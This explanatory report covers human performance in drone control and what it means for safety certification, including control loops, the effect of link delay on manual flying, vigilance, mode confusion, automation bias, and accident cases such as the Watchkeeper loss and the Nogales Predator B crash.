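# Human performance and software agents in drone control, and what they mean for safety certification

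## How a drone is controlled and what certification covers

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, together with its control station on the ground and the radio link between them. Technical writing often calls the aircraft a UAV and the whole system a UAS. People fly drones to take pictures, inspect power lines, look for missing hikers and deliver parcels. The control station can be a handheld box with two sticks or a desk with several screens. The radio link carries commands up and flight data down. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, calls it the C2 link in its glossary *Frequently Used Terms*, and a plainer name is the command link. When it fails, pilots call it a lost link.

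A drone has no pilot on board to watch for hazards. ICAO uses the term "detect and avoid" for the ability to notice conflicting traffic and other hazards, by any means, and respond appropriately. When the drone is nearby, a person on the ground can do this by eye. The EU's drone regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines visual line of sight as flight in which the pilot keeps the aircraft in continuous, unaided view and can steer it clear of aircraft, people and obstacles. Farther away, the pilot depends on information sent over the data link.

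The remote pilot is the person responsible for the flight. C-UAS Hub's *Remote Pilot*, a glossary entry that repeats the European aviation regulator's wording, defines the role as either working the controls by hand or, when the drone flies automatically, monitoring its course while remaining able to intervene and change it at any time. *Towards regulating human oversight*, a study of EU drone law, lists this definition among the places where drones that fly themselves strain the rules. A pilot watching one drone can reasonably promise to intervene at any time, but that promise is much harder to keep when watching twenty.

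### From motor speeds to missions

Software and people keep a drone flying through nested control loops, which are repeated cycles of sensing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. The *Controller Diagrams* of PX4, an open-source autopilot, show how these loops are arranged for a multicopter (a drone held up by several rotors).

Suppose a gust pushes a hovering drone two metres off its spot. The position controller compares where the drone is with where it should be and requests a velocity back towards the spot, in proportion to the error:

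requested velocity = K × (target position − measured position)

With a gain K of 1 per second, a position error of 2 metres produces a requested velocity of 2 metres per second. The velocity controller converts the difference between the requested and actual velocity into an acceleration. The autopilot converts the acceleration into a total thrust and a tilt, since an ordinary multicopter moves sideways by leaning. The attitude controller calculates how fast the drone should rotate to reach that tilt, and the rate controller converts that rotation rate into motor commands. The sensors then measure the new state and the cycle repeats. Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, put the time available for rotor commands at milliseconds to seconds.

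The same nesting extends up to the tasks that people recognise as piloting. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes an inner loop of guidance and motion control, a navigation loop that gets the drone to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of forbidden areas, and an outer loop of mission and payload management. A health-monitoring loop runs alongside these, in which a person or software checks that the drone's systems are working normally. PX4's whole cascade fits inside the innermost loop. It helps to split that loop into stabilising the aircraft and steering it, because a person can steer while software stabilises.

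The order matters because every outer loop depends on the ones inside it. A drone that cannot hold itself level will miss its waypoints, and then it cannot make its delivery. Hand flying therefore comes first for a person's attention and takes a lot of it, so navigation, the mission and the health checks get whatever capacity is left. Cummings and colleagues trace numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US military drone, to crews who broke this order of priority, either because they had no capacity left or because they focused on the wrong loop.

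The flight mode determines how much of the inner control work a person does. PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* describes several modes. In Acro mode, made for rolls and loops, letting go of the sticks only stops the drone rotating, so the pilot has to level it. Stabilized mode levels the drone when the pilot lets go, but lets it drift and gain or lose height. In Position mode the sticks work rather like a car's accelerator, and when the pilot releases them the drone brakes to a stop and holds its place against the wind. All three count as manual flight. In Mission mode the drone flies a plan uploaded beforehand, which is what people usually mean by waypoint flight.

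| Way of flying | Stabilising | Steering | Navigating | Managing the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, Acro mode | person and software | person | person | person |
| By hand, Position mode | software | person, with software braking and holding position | person | person |
| Waypoint flight | software | software | software, on a route a person approved | person |
| Fleet supervision | software | software | software, with a person for the exceptions | person and software |

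Fleet supervision raises the hardest questions about certification. Suppose one supervisor at a delivery service watches 20 drones, and each drone needs attention three times an hour for 30 seconds, perhaps because a van is parked on its landing spot or its battery is draining faster than planned. The supervisor then handles 60 requests an hour, which take 30 minutes in total. Nobody could do this while also flying a drone by hand. Cummings and colleagues compared studies of one person controlling several vehicles, and in every study the researchers had given the innermost control loop to software without discussing the choice.

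### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in controlling an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives definitions that fit drones well. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until the person approves it. The paper recommends this for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as choosing a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while the person receives status updates and offers guidance, which suits decisions that come too fast for a person to approve each one. With the human out of the loop, the software acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions, and this may be the only option when communication fails. For example, the human is out of the loop when a drone loses its link and uses PX4's Return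 mode to climb to a safe altitude, follow a clear path home and land.

These phrases apply to one loop at a time. The delivery supervisor might have to approve every change of landing spot, and so be in the loop for that decision, but on the loop for navigation and out of the loop for stabilising. A regulator therefore learns very little from "there is a human in the loop" without knowing which loop and what the person can do there. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces the phrase to diagrams of real control loops, in which a person sits between sensor and actuator and sees the effect of each action. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only keeping them informed. The paper mainly criticises decision systems that give the person no such feedback. Drones do provide it, over the command link, so the criticism applies less to them, but a supervisor whose screen shows 20 moving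 dots can easily be informed without being in any meaningful control loop.

A person on the loop still has work to do. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) lists the usual ways a person steps in: making a new plan, overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission from the software, or temporarily taking control. The person needs situation awareness to do any of these in time.

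### What the supervisor knows, and how hard the work is

In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A supervisor who notices that drone 14 has 30% of its battery left has reached the first level. To reach the second, the supervisor must understand that 30% is too little for this point in the route because the drone has been flying into a headwind. To reach the third, the supervisor must foresee that the drone will not get home and has perhaps four minutes to land somewhere safe. People can stop at any of these levels, and a display that shows the battery figure clearly may not help them reach the second or third.

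Workload is how much of a person's limited capacity a task uses. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person can supply. The paper distinguishes workload from task load, the amount of work that arrives from outside. The delivery supervisor's task load is 60 requests an hour whoever does the job, but the workload will be higher for a tired novice than for a rested veteran.

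Performance tends to follow an inverted U as workload rises. When workload is low, alertness drops, and when it is high, people make mistakes because they have too much information and too little time. The curve doesn't give a figure for the best workload, and performance at low workload varies more than it suggests. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), participants spent four hours overseeing simulated vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half of that time. Yet four of the five best performers let their attention wander for more than a third of the session, and the runner-up, who scored 1% below the winner, did well by looking back just often enough to help the automation when needed. Underload is therefore a hazard, but some people manage it, which an average would hide.

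Researchers estimate workload from questionnaires, from performance on the task or on an added second task, and from signals from the body. Planke and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements while five aerospace students controlled several drones in a wildfire-detection exercise. The two signals combined correlated at about 0.73 with a task index computed from the mission data. The sample was small, and Planke and colleagues cite reviews that found no workload measure valid for every kind of task. Anyone certifying a workload limit would first have to decide how to measure workload.

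A cognitive agent is anything in the control loop that perceives, decides and acts, whether a person or a program. Some engineers use the term only for a particular kind of software. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) describes a design in which a planner draws up the mission and a "cognitive agent", built on the Soar architecture, reacts to events the plan did not cover. Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that automation in general cannot supply the judgement the outer loop needs, but that claim is now dated. The broad sense is more useful for safety because it lets us ask the same questions about the supervisor and the autopilot, such as what information each gets, how often each chooses wrongly, and how long each takes. Blasch, Bin and Liu use the broad sense in *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (2021), where they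 name both the human and the drone's controller as cognitive agents.

### The separate approvals

Aviation authorities mostly approve people and machines separately. Certifying something means officially confirming that it meets a standard, and a drone service can need up to four such approvals.

One kind of certification covers the remote pilot. A licence, or for small drones a simpler certificate of competence, shows that the pilot has the required knowledge and, for riskier flying, the required skill. Under the EU's rules for low-risk flights, someone who wants to fly a drone of the light C1 class takes an online course and then a 40-question multiple-choice exam online, with a pass mark of 75%. Human performance limitations, such as the effects of tiredness, are one of the exam's nine subjects, but a candidate can pass without anyone observing how they perform when tired.

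Regulators can also approve a drone's design by issuing a type certificate. In the US, separate certificates cover production of that design and the airworthiness of each aircraft. Mishra and Palanisamy report that the manufacturer EHang received a type certificate for its autonomous EH216-S, the first for any electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Most small drones fly without one, because the EU requires type certificates only in its highest-risk category and lets authorities ask for them in the middle one.

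Airborne software has its own standard, DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration uses in certification. Developers assign each piece of software one of five levels according to how much harm its failure could do. The greater the potential harm, the more evidence they must produce that the code meets its requirements and that the tests exercise it thoroughly.

The remaining approval is for the operation, meaning who will fly which drone, where, and over which people. It goes to the operating organisation, the company or body that runs the flights (regulators call it the "UAS operator"). In the EU's middle category, "specific", that organisation usually carries out a risk assessment, commonly using a method called SORA, and applies for an authorisation. For a few standard scenarios, it can instead declare that it will apply a fixed list of protective measures. The US has its own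 rules for the same purpose.

The delivery service's supervisor has passed the examination, the drone has a type certificate, and the software team has the required DO-178C evidence. None of these approvals covers whether the supervisor, near the end of a busy hour with several drones sending alerts at once, will notice the one in real trouble and choose correctly in time. Only the authorisation of the operation considers people and machines together, and how well it does so depends on what the authority asks for.

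Blasch and colleagues' paper is mainly about certifying artificial intelligence. Its table of existing certificates has one row for an aircraft's airworthiness, another for software assurance, and others for human licences. They point out that human performance matters whenever a person interacts with the system. The system consists of the human, the machine, the AI methods and the data, so certifying the human apart from the machine "does not necessarily certify the 'system.'" For example, they suggest that a self-driving car's AI could switch itself off when fog makes the camera images too noisy, and hand the controls back to the driver. A test of the software would count this as a safe outcome, but the driver has to take over without warning in the worst conditions of the trip, which no driving test includes.

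The paper has no measurements of people to support its claim that separate approvals leave a dangerous gap. Its one experiment compares ways of merging infrared and visible-light images, and the results suggest that merged images might be approved for distances under 4 km. Testing the claim would require studies of people at the controls.

A fair objection is that drivers and cars get separate approvals, and this works tolerably well. But the driving test takes place in an already certified car, on real roads, and is much like the driving that follows. Blasch and colleagues propose that certification for people working with AI could copy this approach. They also warn that AI software may change as its data change, so a person may end up working with a different machine from the one they qualified on. For the delivery supervisor, an equivalent test would have to take place at the actual desk,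 with the current software, 20 drones in the air and a failure the candidate does not expect.

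## Flying by hand over a delayed radio link

A pilot steering a drone by hand does much the same job as the autopilot's position controller, but more slowly, and the command link adds further delay. Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing* describes how US Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Pioneer and Predator drones to find the delay at which pilots lose control. Control theory gives a first estimate of that delay.

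### The pilot as a controller

In 1974 Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel reviewed three decades of experiments on human control for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. In the basic experiment, a person uses a small stick to make a machine follow a randomly wandering target. The screen shows only the error, which is the gap between the target and the machine. The experimenters change how the machine responds to the stick and compare the stick movements with the error.

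One highly trained instructor pilot changed technique depending on what the stick controlled. When the stick set the machine's speed, the pilot's movements were close to a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set its acceleration, copying the error would have made the machine swing ever more widely, so the pilot reacted to how fast the error was changing. Anticipating the error this way raised the delay to 0.43 seconds.

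Pilot and machine taken together hardly changed, though. Over the range of frequencies that matters most for control, the pair behaved like an integrator with a delay, which means that the machine closed the gap at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier:

speed of correction = ω_c × (error τ seconds ago)

This is McRuer's crossover model. Apart from the delay τ, it is the equation of the autopilot's position controller, with ω_c in place of the gain K. Engineers usually write it in terms of frequency:

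Y_p(jω) × Y_c(jω) ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Y_p describes the pilot, Y_c describes the machine, ω is the frequency of the motion in radians per second, and j is the square root of −1. The pilot can correct errors that change more slowly than the crossover frequency ω_c but can do little about faster ones.

Every correction arrives late, and if it arrives late enough it pushes the machine further off. The phase margin measures, as an angle, how far the loop is from that point:

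phase margin = π/2 − ω_c τ

When the margin is zero, the drone swings back and forth forever, and when it is negative, the swings grow. Suppose a pilot works at 3 radians per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The margin is then 1.57 − 0.60 = 0.97 radians, or about 56 degrees, and an error dies out quickly, each swing about a ninth the size of the one before.

*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) defines τ to include transport delays, so we can add the radio link's delay to the pilot's own. With an added delay of 0.25 seconds, the margin falls to about 13 degrees. The drone then swings from side to side about once a second, and each swing is four fifths as large as the last. With 0.5 seconds, the loop is unstable unless the pilot makes gentler corrections, which lowers ω_c.

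| Added link delay | Total delay | Phase margin at 3 rad/s | ω_c that would restore 56° |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 s | 56° | 3.0 rad/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.45 s | 13° | 1.3 rad/s |
| 0.50 s | 0.70 s | −30° (unstable) | 0.86 rad/s |

In the AGARD review, the typical tracking error for a slowly moving target is inversely proportional to ω_c, so a pilot who slows from 3 to 0.86 radians per second should expect errors about three and a half times as large. The drone stays controllable but strays further from its path, which matters a great deal near the ground.

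The model also explains why the flight mode matters so much. In PX4's Position mode the stick roughly sets the drone's speed, as in the 0.14-second case. In Stabilized mode it sets the tilt, which produces sideways acceleration, as in the 0.43-second case. The extra 0.29 seconds reduces the loop's margin slightly more than a quarter-second of link delay would. These delays come from one person, and another pilot's would differ, but changing mode can evidently add as much margin as a much faster radio.

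For a real drone, the crossover model is best used to explain why delay harms control and roughly when it does, while pass-or-fail judgments have to come from experiments. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* restricts the model to displays that show only the error. When people see the target and their own motion separately, they adopt a huge variety of strategies, and a camera picture gives them much of that freedom. Lloyd (2012), in *The Effect of Control and Display Lag*, adds that the model breaks down for long delays and cannot predict whether a pilot will land successfully.

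Pilots facing long delays may also stop steering continuously. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, describe a "go-and-wait" strategy, in which the pilot makes an input and waits to see its effect before making the next. This works reasonably well for a multicopter in Position mode, because the drone brakes and hovers during the wait, but an aeroplane on final approach keeps descending.

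### What the pilot cannot feel, hear or see

Pilots in a cockpit feel gusts through the seat, hear the engine change note, and see the horizon tilt at the edge of their vision. Remote pilots mostly lose these cues. In *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, a NASA-led paper for ICAO's drone panel, Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) warn that this makes it harder to stay aware of the aircraft's state. They add that airline pilots make errors fairly often but the crew usually notices and corrects them quickly, which may be harder for a pilot who is far from the aircraft.

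McCarley and Wickens explain that a narrow camera picture leaves out the scenery streaming past at the sides, which people use to judge their own movement at low level. The pilot also has to pan the camera more to look for other aircraft. A coarse picture hides distant traffic until it is closer, and a low frame rate makes its motion harder to notice. Improving the picture's width, resolution and frame rate together takes link capacity that the drone may not have, so designers have to decide which information the task needs most.

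Watching the drone directly from the ground avoids the camera's limits but creates control reversal. Pushing the stick right moves the drone to the pilot's right when it is flying away, but to the pilot's left when it is flying towards them. In the crossover model, a reversal flips the sign of the correction, so each attempt to reduce the error increases it, and the loop is unstable even with no delay. Trained pilots learn to swap the directions, but they first have to notice which way the drone is facing. A pilot flying by a nose camera doesn't have this problem, because the view turns with the aircraft.

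### What experiments with delay have found

Delays of up to a tenth of a second seem to make pilots work harder. Singh (2025), in *Cognitive and Performance Effects of Latency and Sensitivity in Drone Control*, tested nine drone pilots in a racing simulator with delays of 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds while a headset recorded their brain activity. At medium stick sensitivity, going from 10 to 100 milliseconds raised a stress score by 13% among novices and by 6% among pilots with more than 100 flight hours. This fits the crossover model, in which a 100-millisecond delay removes about 17 degrees of phase margin at 3 radians per second. The stress figures are uncertain, however, because the study had only nine pilots across three skill levels and Singh's text gives larger increases than the tables do. Singh also gives no figures for how accurately anyone flew.

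Accuracy suffers at somewhat longer delays. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people drive a simulated ground robot along a route with delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. Participants slowed down as the delay grew, as the model predicts, but still strayed further from the route. Both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. A drone pilot may well have less room for error, since a ground robot can stop without falling.

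Delay is a much bigger problem when landing an aeroplane. Lloyd had 13 people fly landing approaches in a simulator, using the view from a nose camera, with 0, 240 or 1,000 milliseconds of added delay. Each person flew eight scored approaches at each delay, half of them with a sudden crosswind gust. Two coders judged from the flight path whether the pilot's control over the last 2,000 feet was safe. They rated 2% of the approaches unsafe with no added delay, 24% at 240 milliseconds and 92% at 1,000. The typical deviation from the ideal path rose from 44 feet to 59 and then 133. The deviation figures leave out one participant, who kept crashing within seconds of taking control at the longest delay.

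An "unsafe" approach here means one with erratic control, and many of these would not necessarily have ended in a crash. The simulation stopped 400 feet short of the touchdown markers, so nobody landed. Lloyd concluded that a delay of 240 milliseconds might be a manageable risk and that a delay of 1,000 milliseconds was unsafe on every measure.

In *Effect of Control Latency on Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Zingale and Taylor (2015) at the FAA tested 11 drone pilots on take-off and landing with delays of 180, 494, 750 or 1,026 milliseconds between a control input and its visible effect. As the delay grew, pilots strayed more from the pattern and rated the handling worse, and delays above 494 milliseconds clearly hurt performance compared with the baseline. This result is hard to compare with Lloyd's, which looks stricter, because the two studies scored different things and neither tested a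 delay between 240 and 494 milliseconds. A threshold in such a study depends partly on which delays the researchers chose to test.

Satellite links can be even slower. Rehder, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of communication delays on pilot workload and performance in RPAS landings*, asked 18 Brazilian Air Force pilots to fly a simulated drone through a line of rings towards an unfamiliar airport, with a two-second delay and three different displays. All the scored flights had the delay, so the study cannot show the delay's effect. Pilots who flew further from the centre of the rings tended to report more workload during the flight, but the correlation was only 0.42, and 0.26 for a questionnaire after each flight. A regulator would therefore learn rather little about how well pilots flew by asking them how hard the landing felt.

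Displays can hide some of the delay. McCarley and Wickens describe a 1999 experiment by Van Erp and Van Breda, who laid a computer-drawn grid over the picture from a drone's camera. The grid moved as soon as the person moved the control, before the next image arrived, and people tracked targets better with it when the picture updated slowly. This works because the computer can predict how the camera will respond to the control, but it cannot account for a gust until data showing its effect arrives from the drone.

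### Accidents by control method

The best-known comparison of drone types is Kevin Williams's 2004 analysis of US military accidents for the FAA. McCarley and Wickens cite it for the claim that military drones crashed several times as often as crewed aircraft, and they cite a 2001 Defense Department report for the claim that some types crashed more than thirty times as often. Both claims are often repeated, but they predate the small multicopters that most people now fly, so neither is a fair estimate of a delivery drone's crash rate.

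On the Hunter and the Pioneer, a pilot standing near the runway handled take-off and landing by watching the aircraft. Williams found that errors in those two phases made up 67% of the Hunter's human-factors accidents and 78% of the Pioneer's. The proportion was lower for other types, including the Predator, which is flown from inside a control station, and the Global Hawk, which takes off and lands automatically. Williams also linked a high number of mishaps to control reversal, which affects pilots who watch from outside but not those who fly by a nose camera. That link supports the view that controlling the aircraft by watching it from outside helped cause the errors.

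These percentages are shares of the accidents that involved human factors, not of all accidents. If human factors had played a part in 30 of every 100 Pioneer accidents, a 78% share would mean that pilots' take-off and landing errors contributed to about 23 of the 100. A high share can also mean that crews made few other kinds of mistake. The aircraft differed in size, age and mission as well as in control method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of where the pilot stood.

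### What the link and the control station must provide

Limiting average delay is not enough to make a link safe. *The Reliability of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Performance under Communication Loss* (2025) combines three measures from an aviation concept called required communication performance into one: transaction time (how long an exchange takes), availability (whether the link works when someone needs it) and continuity (whether an exchange is completed once it starts). Its simulations randomly varied latency and availability for a fast remotely piloted aircraft and mapped how often the aircraft completed a route of waypoints.

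The delay limit itself should depend on what the pilot has to do. Rearranging the phase margin formula gives a budget for the link:

longest link delay = (π/2 − required margin) / ω_c − pilot's own delay

Suppose a designer wants a phase margin of 45 degrees and the pilot's own delay is 0.2 seconds. A task that needs 3 radians per second then leaves only about 0.06 seconds for link delay, while a task that needs 1 radian per second leaves nearly 0.6. A single limit on link delay for all drones would therefore be too strict for some tasks and dangerous for others.

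Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, because participants' speed and brain signals stopped changing beyond that point. That seems a poor choice of safety limit, since accuracy had already worsened by 300 milliseconds and the levelling-off may only mean that people had run out of ways to compensate.

Any figure for the delay has to cover the whole path from the pilot's hand to the picture of the drone responding, including the time computers spend processing signals. AURA Network Systems tested a voice link end to end in this way. It sent speech from a stand-in pilot over its ground radios to a drone and on to a stand-in air traffic controller, then compared the total delay with the requirements of DO-377B, a US industry standard for command links.

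Shively and colleagues note that some control stations would fail the design standards for aircraft cockpits, and they count managing the radio link among the pilot's tasks. The pilot has to know the link's current state, predict how its quality will change along the route, and diagnose problems. The station should therefore show the current delay and warn the pilot of poor reception ahead while there is still time to turn back. Shively and colleagues assume one person per drone. A supervisor with 20 drones would have 20 links to watch, and could hardly do this without software that points out the worst one.

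The surest way to reduce the effect of link delay is to run the fast control loops on board. The supervisor then sends goals, such as a new waypoint, and the drone makes its own corrections many times a second. If a van is parked on a delivery drone's landing spot, the supervisor can choose another, and half a second of delay hardly matters in a 30-second task. If the supervisor had to steer the drone down by hand, the same delay could make the control loop unstable. McCarley and Wickens recommended research on whether a drone should adjust its level of automation to the current delay, and the crossover model gives a reason for it to do so.

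Automatic take-off and landing removed the stick errors of the Hunter and Pioneer pilots, along with control reversal, but people still had to plan the flights. McCarley and Wickens, again drawing on Williams, report that planning a flight for a fully automated system could take many weeks, and a planning mistake can be as dangerous as a stick error. Automation can also make it harder for a pilot to step in quickly, and pilots still need to fly by hand as a backup. In Rehder and colleagues' scenario, a fault leaves the drone flyable but unable to accept new landing settings, so a pilot has to land it by hand at an unfamiliar airport with a two-second delay. A pilot who relies on automatic landing every day will have had little recent practice at this.

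## Watching automation and taking over when it fails

A pilot who leaves the fast control loops to software must instead watch the software and take over when it fails. A takeover is a change from automatic flight to human control or decision. It can mean steering by hand, but a fleet supervisor is more likely to choose a new landing spot or order a turn. Either way, the person has to watch, notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, and act. Each step tends to fail in its own way, and a 2006 drone crash in Arizona involved several of these failures.

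### Watching

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, tested how long it lasts in a US Army drone simulator. Twenty-two soldiers watched a map for four hours, with a short break halfway, and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile symbol appeared. About four events came up each minute in one half of the session and 19 in the other. At the slow rate, the soldiers responded correctly to about 92% of events in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15, and roughly 80% after that. At the fast rate they averaged 91% with no significant decline, although on a second day their accuracy slipped at the fast rate too.

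The soldiers were not drone crews and had gone without caffeine for at least 16 hours, and the decline at the slow rate only just reached statistical significance. The result is believable mainly because it agrees with decades of vigilance research, which often finds a decline within half an hour. Kelley and colleagues also tried two remedies, a second task and a bright light fixed to a visor, but some groups had only five people, so they could not tell whether either helped.

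Anyone who counts on a supervisor to spot a silent fault should therefore plan for 80% rather than 92%. Even 80% may be too high, since the soldiers had something to respond to every 15 seconds and the delivery supervisor gets requests less often. Those requests may help keep the supervisor alert, but each one also draws attention away from the other 19 drones.

Drone crews who work shifts get tired as well as bored. Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, studied 28 people at a Nevada air base who worked in shifts on Predator missions for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Before and after a shift they took a ten-minute reaction test and did mental arithmetic, and the pilots among them flew a short simulated manoeuvre. Performance fell during day, evening and night shifts. On questionnaires, 54% met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder,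 compared with 7% of a reference group who flew on crewed radar aircraft.

The unit had worked a wartime schedule for more than three years, so a delivery company should not expect a figure like 54%. The finding about flying hours probably applies better to such a company. All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying time, and those who met the criteria for the disorder had flown about as many hours as those who did not. Limiting flying hours would not have singled out the tired crew members, so a useful fatigue rule would also need to cover sleep and the time of day.

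### Noticing

Complacency means checking an automatic system less often than its real reliability justifies, typically because it has always worked. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues draw lessons for crewless ships from a drone accident and attribute lax monitoring to people overestimating what a system can do. Training alone is unlikely to cure this, because each check takes attention away from something else. A supervisor who looks at drone 7's battery for the hundredth time, and again finds it normal, isn't watching the other drones in that moment. Checking less often is therefore fairly sensible, but the supervisor may miss a rare fault that another check would have caught.

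Designers add alerts so that people don't have to find every problem by looking, but alerts only help people who believe them. In *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues asked 18 pilots to land a simulated drone at an airport in Santa Rosa, California. The pilots used a detect-and-avoid system designed for cruising flight, which treated traffic within about 1.2 km as too close. One leg of the airport's normal landing circuit was about 0.9 km from the runway, so aircraft in their correct positions could set off alerts.

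The pilots had trouble telling the needless alerts from the real ones. They responded more slowly than pilots in earlier NASA experiments on cruising flight, and they came too close to other aircraft more often. Landing is busier than cruising, so the needless alerts may not explain the whole difference. But a regulator can't assume that a response time measured in one setting will hold in another where far more alerts are needless.

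### Understanding

Mode confusion happens when a person thinks the automation is doing one thing while it is doing another. In June 2018, mode confusion led a crew to destroy a healthy Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone. Lynch and colleagues reconstruct the accident from the official report. The drone was landing itself at West Wales Airport in a gusty crosswind. It touched the runway, but the landing system did not register the contact, so the drone aborted and began to climb for another try.

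By then the drone had drifted over the grass. Its camera now faced backwards, and when the crew saw grass on the video feed, they concluded that the drone had landed and run off the runway. The pilot pressed the manual abort button and got no response, because the drone was already aborting. Two seconds later the pilot cut the engine. The drone was 40 feet up, and it glided across a road and into a tree.

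Five people were in the control station, including an instructor and a spare pilot, who also called out "engine cut". None of them noticed the inconspicuous, silent message showing that the landing system had aborted. If they had done nothing, the drone would probably have flown round and tried again. The extra people added little protection because they all relied on the same misleading picture. Another person adds protection only if they check something different, such as the altitude reading.

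### Deciding

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automatic system indicates without checking it against other evidence. People can follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no prompt. A NASA experiment suggests how much pilots rely on a system's label for a threat. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) had 15 experienced pilots fly a simulated Reaper, a large military drone, through other traffic. The pilots had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, meaning roughly 1.2 km to the side or 140 metres above or below, with extra room when aircraft were closing fast.

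In the most urgent encounters, the first alert came only 15 or 25 seconds before the drone would lose that separation. One group of pilots got only yellow caution alerts, which normally mean there is time to consult air traffic control before changing course. A second group also heard a spoken warning to manoeuvre at once, and a third heard the warning and saw a red symbol.

| Alerts in urgent encounters | Called air traffic control first | Average time from alert to first command | Lost separation |
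|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 76% | 12.6 s | 47% |
| Spoken warning | 42% | 8.9 s | 41% |
| Spoken warning and red symbol | 12% | 8.1 s | 16% |

Monk and colleagues had trained the caution-only pilots to judge for themselves whether there was time to call. The pilots usually called anyway, and this accounted for 39 of the group's 43 losses of separation. The study was not designed to measure automation bias, and habit may explain part of the result, since pilots ordinarily ask before leaving their route. Even so, an alert that understated the danger led experienced pilots to call first when they should have manoeuvred first. The 41% in the middle row is less informative, because most of that group's badly chosen manoeuvres came from two pilots who each had one poor session.

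People also reject good advice. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reviews simulator tests of ACAS Xu, a system that gives drone pilots last-moment instructions such as "climb" or "turn left". Pilots complied with 94% of instructions to climb or descend and 94% of first instructions to turn, but with fewer than half of turn instructions from the fourth update onwards, apparently because there were so many. Even at 94% compliance, pilots did not follow about one instruction in 17, which is a lot for the last step before a collision.

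### Acting

In NASA's simulations, drone pilots responding to an urgent warning spent more than half of their response time entering the command at the control station. Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, separated the time before pilots began to enter a change from the time they spent entering it. On average, pilots took 3.8 to 4.8 seconds to begin, depending on the display, and another 4.2 to 6.1 seconds to enter the command.

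In an earlier simulation, two of the four displays worked out a single avoiding manoeuvre and loaded it into the controls, ready to send. Pilots took 2.2 and 3.3 seconds to enter the command with these displays, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 seconds with the other two. This saves about five seconds but carries some risk of automation bias, because a pilot can accept a bad suggestion as quickly as a good one.

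A quick response is no help if the control does something the pilot does not expect, which is how the flight near Nogales went wrong.

### The crash near Nogales

The main public account is *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, adds extracts from the factual report.

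In the early hours of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was flying a Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, along the Mexican border. The pilot, an employee of the manufacturer, sat in a control station at an Army airfield in Arizona. He flew from one of two nearly identical consoles while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, he could move control to the agent's.

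Each console had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the drone, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed it and stopped the engine, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle position.

The pilot had flown from 7 to 9 in the evening and took over again at 3 in the morning. Soon afterwards, a screen on console 1 went blank and came back with frozen data. The pilot told the agent in the other seat that he needed it, and the agent left the station. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers on console 2 to those on console 1 before switching, with a technician helping from the second seat. He did not use the checklist or ask for help, and later said he had been in a "hurry". The lever on console 2 was still in the middle, so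 when he switched control, the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on console 2 showed no engine data, because camera operators don't need it. A lower display showed engine warnings mixed with others, in no order of urgency. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician took it for a lost satellite connection. The pilot also could not tell whether console 2 had frozen too.

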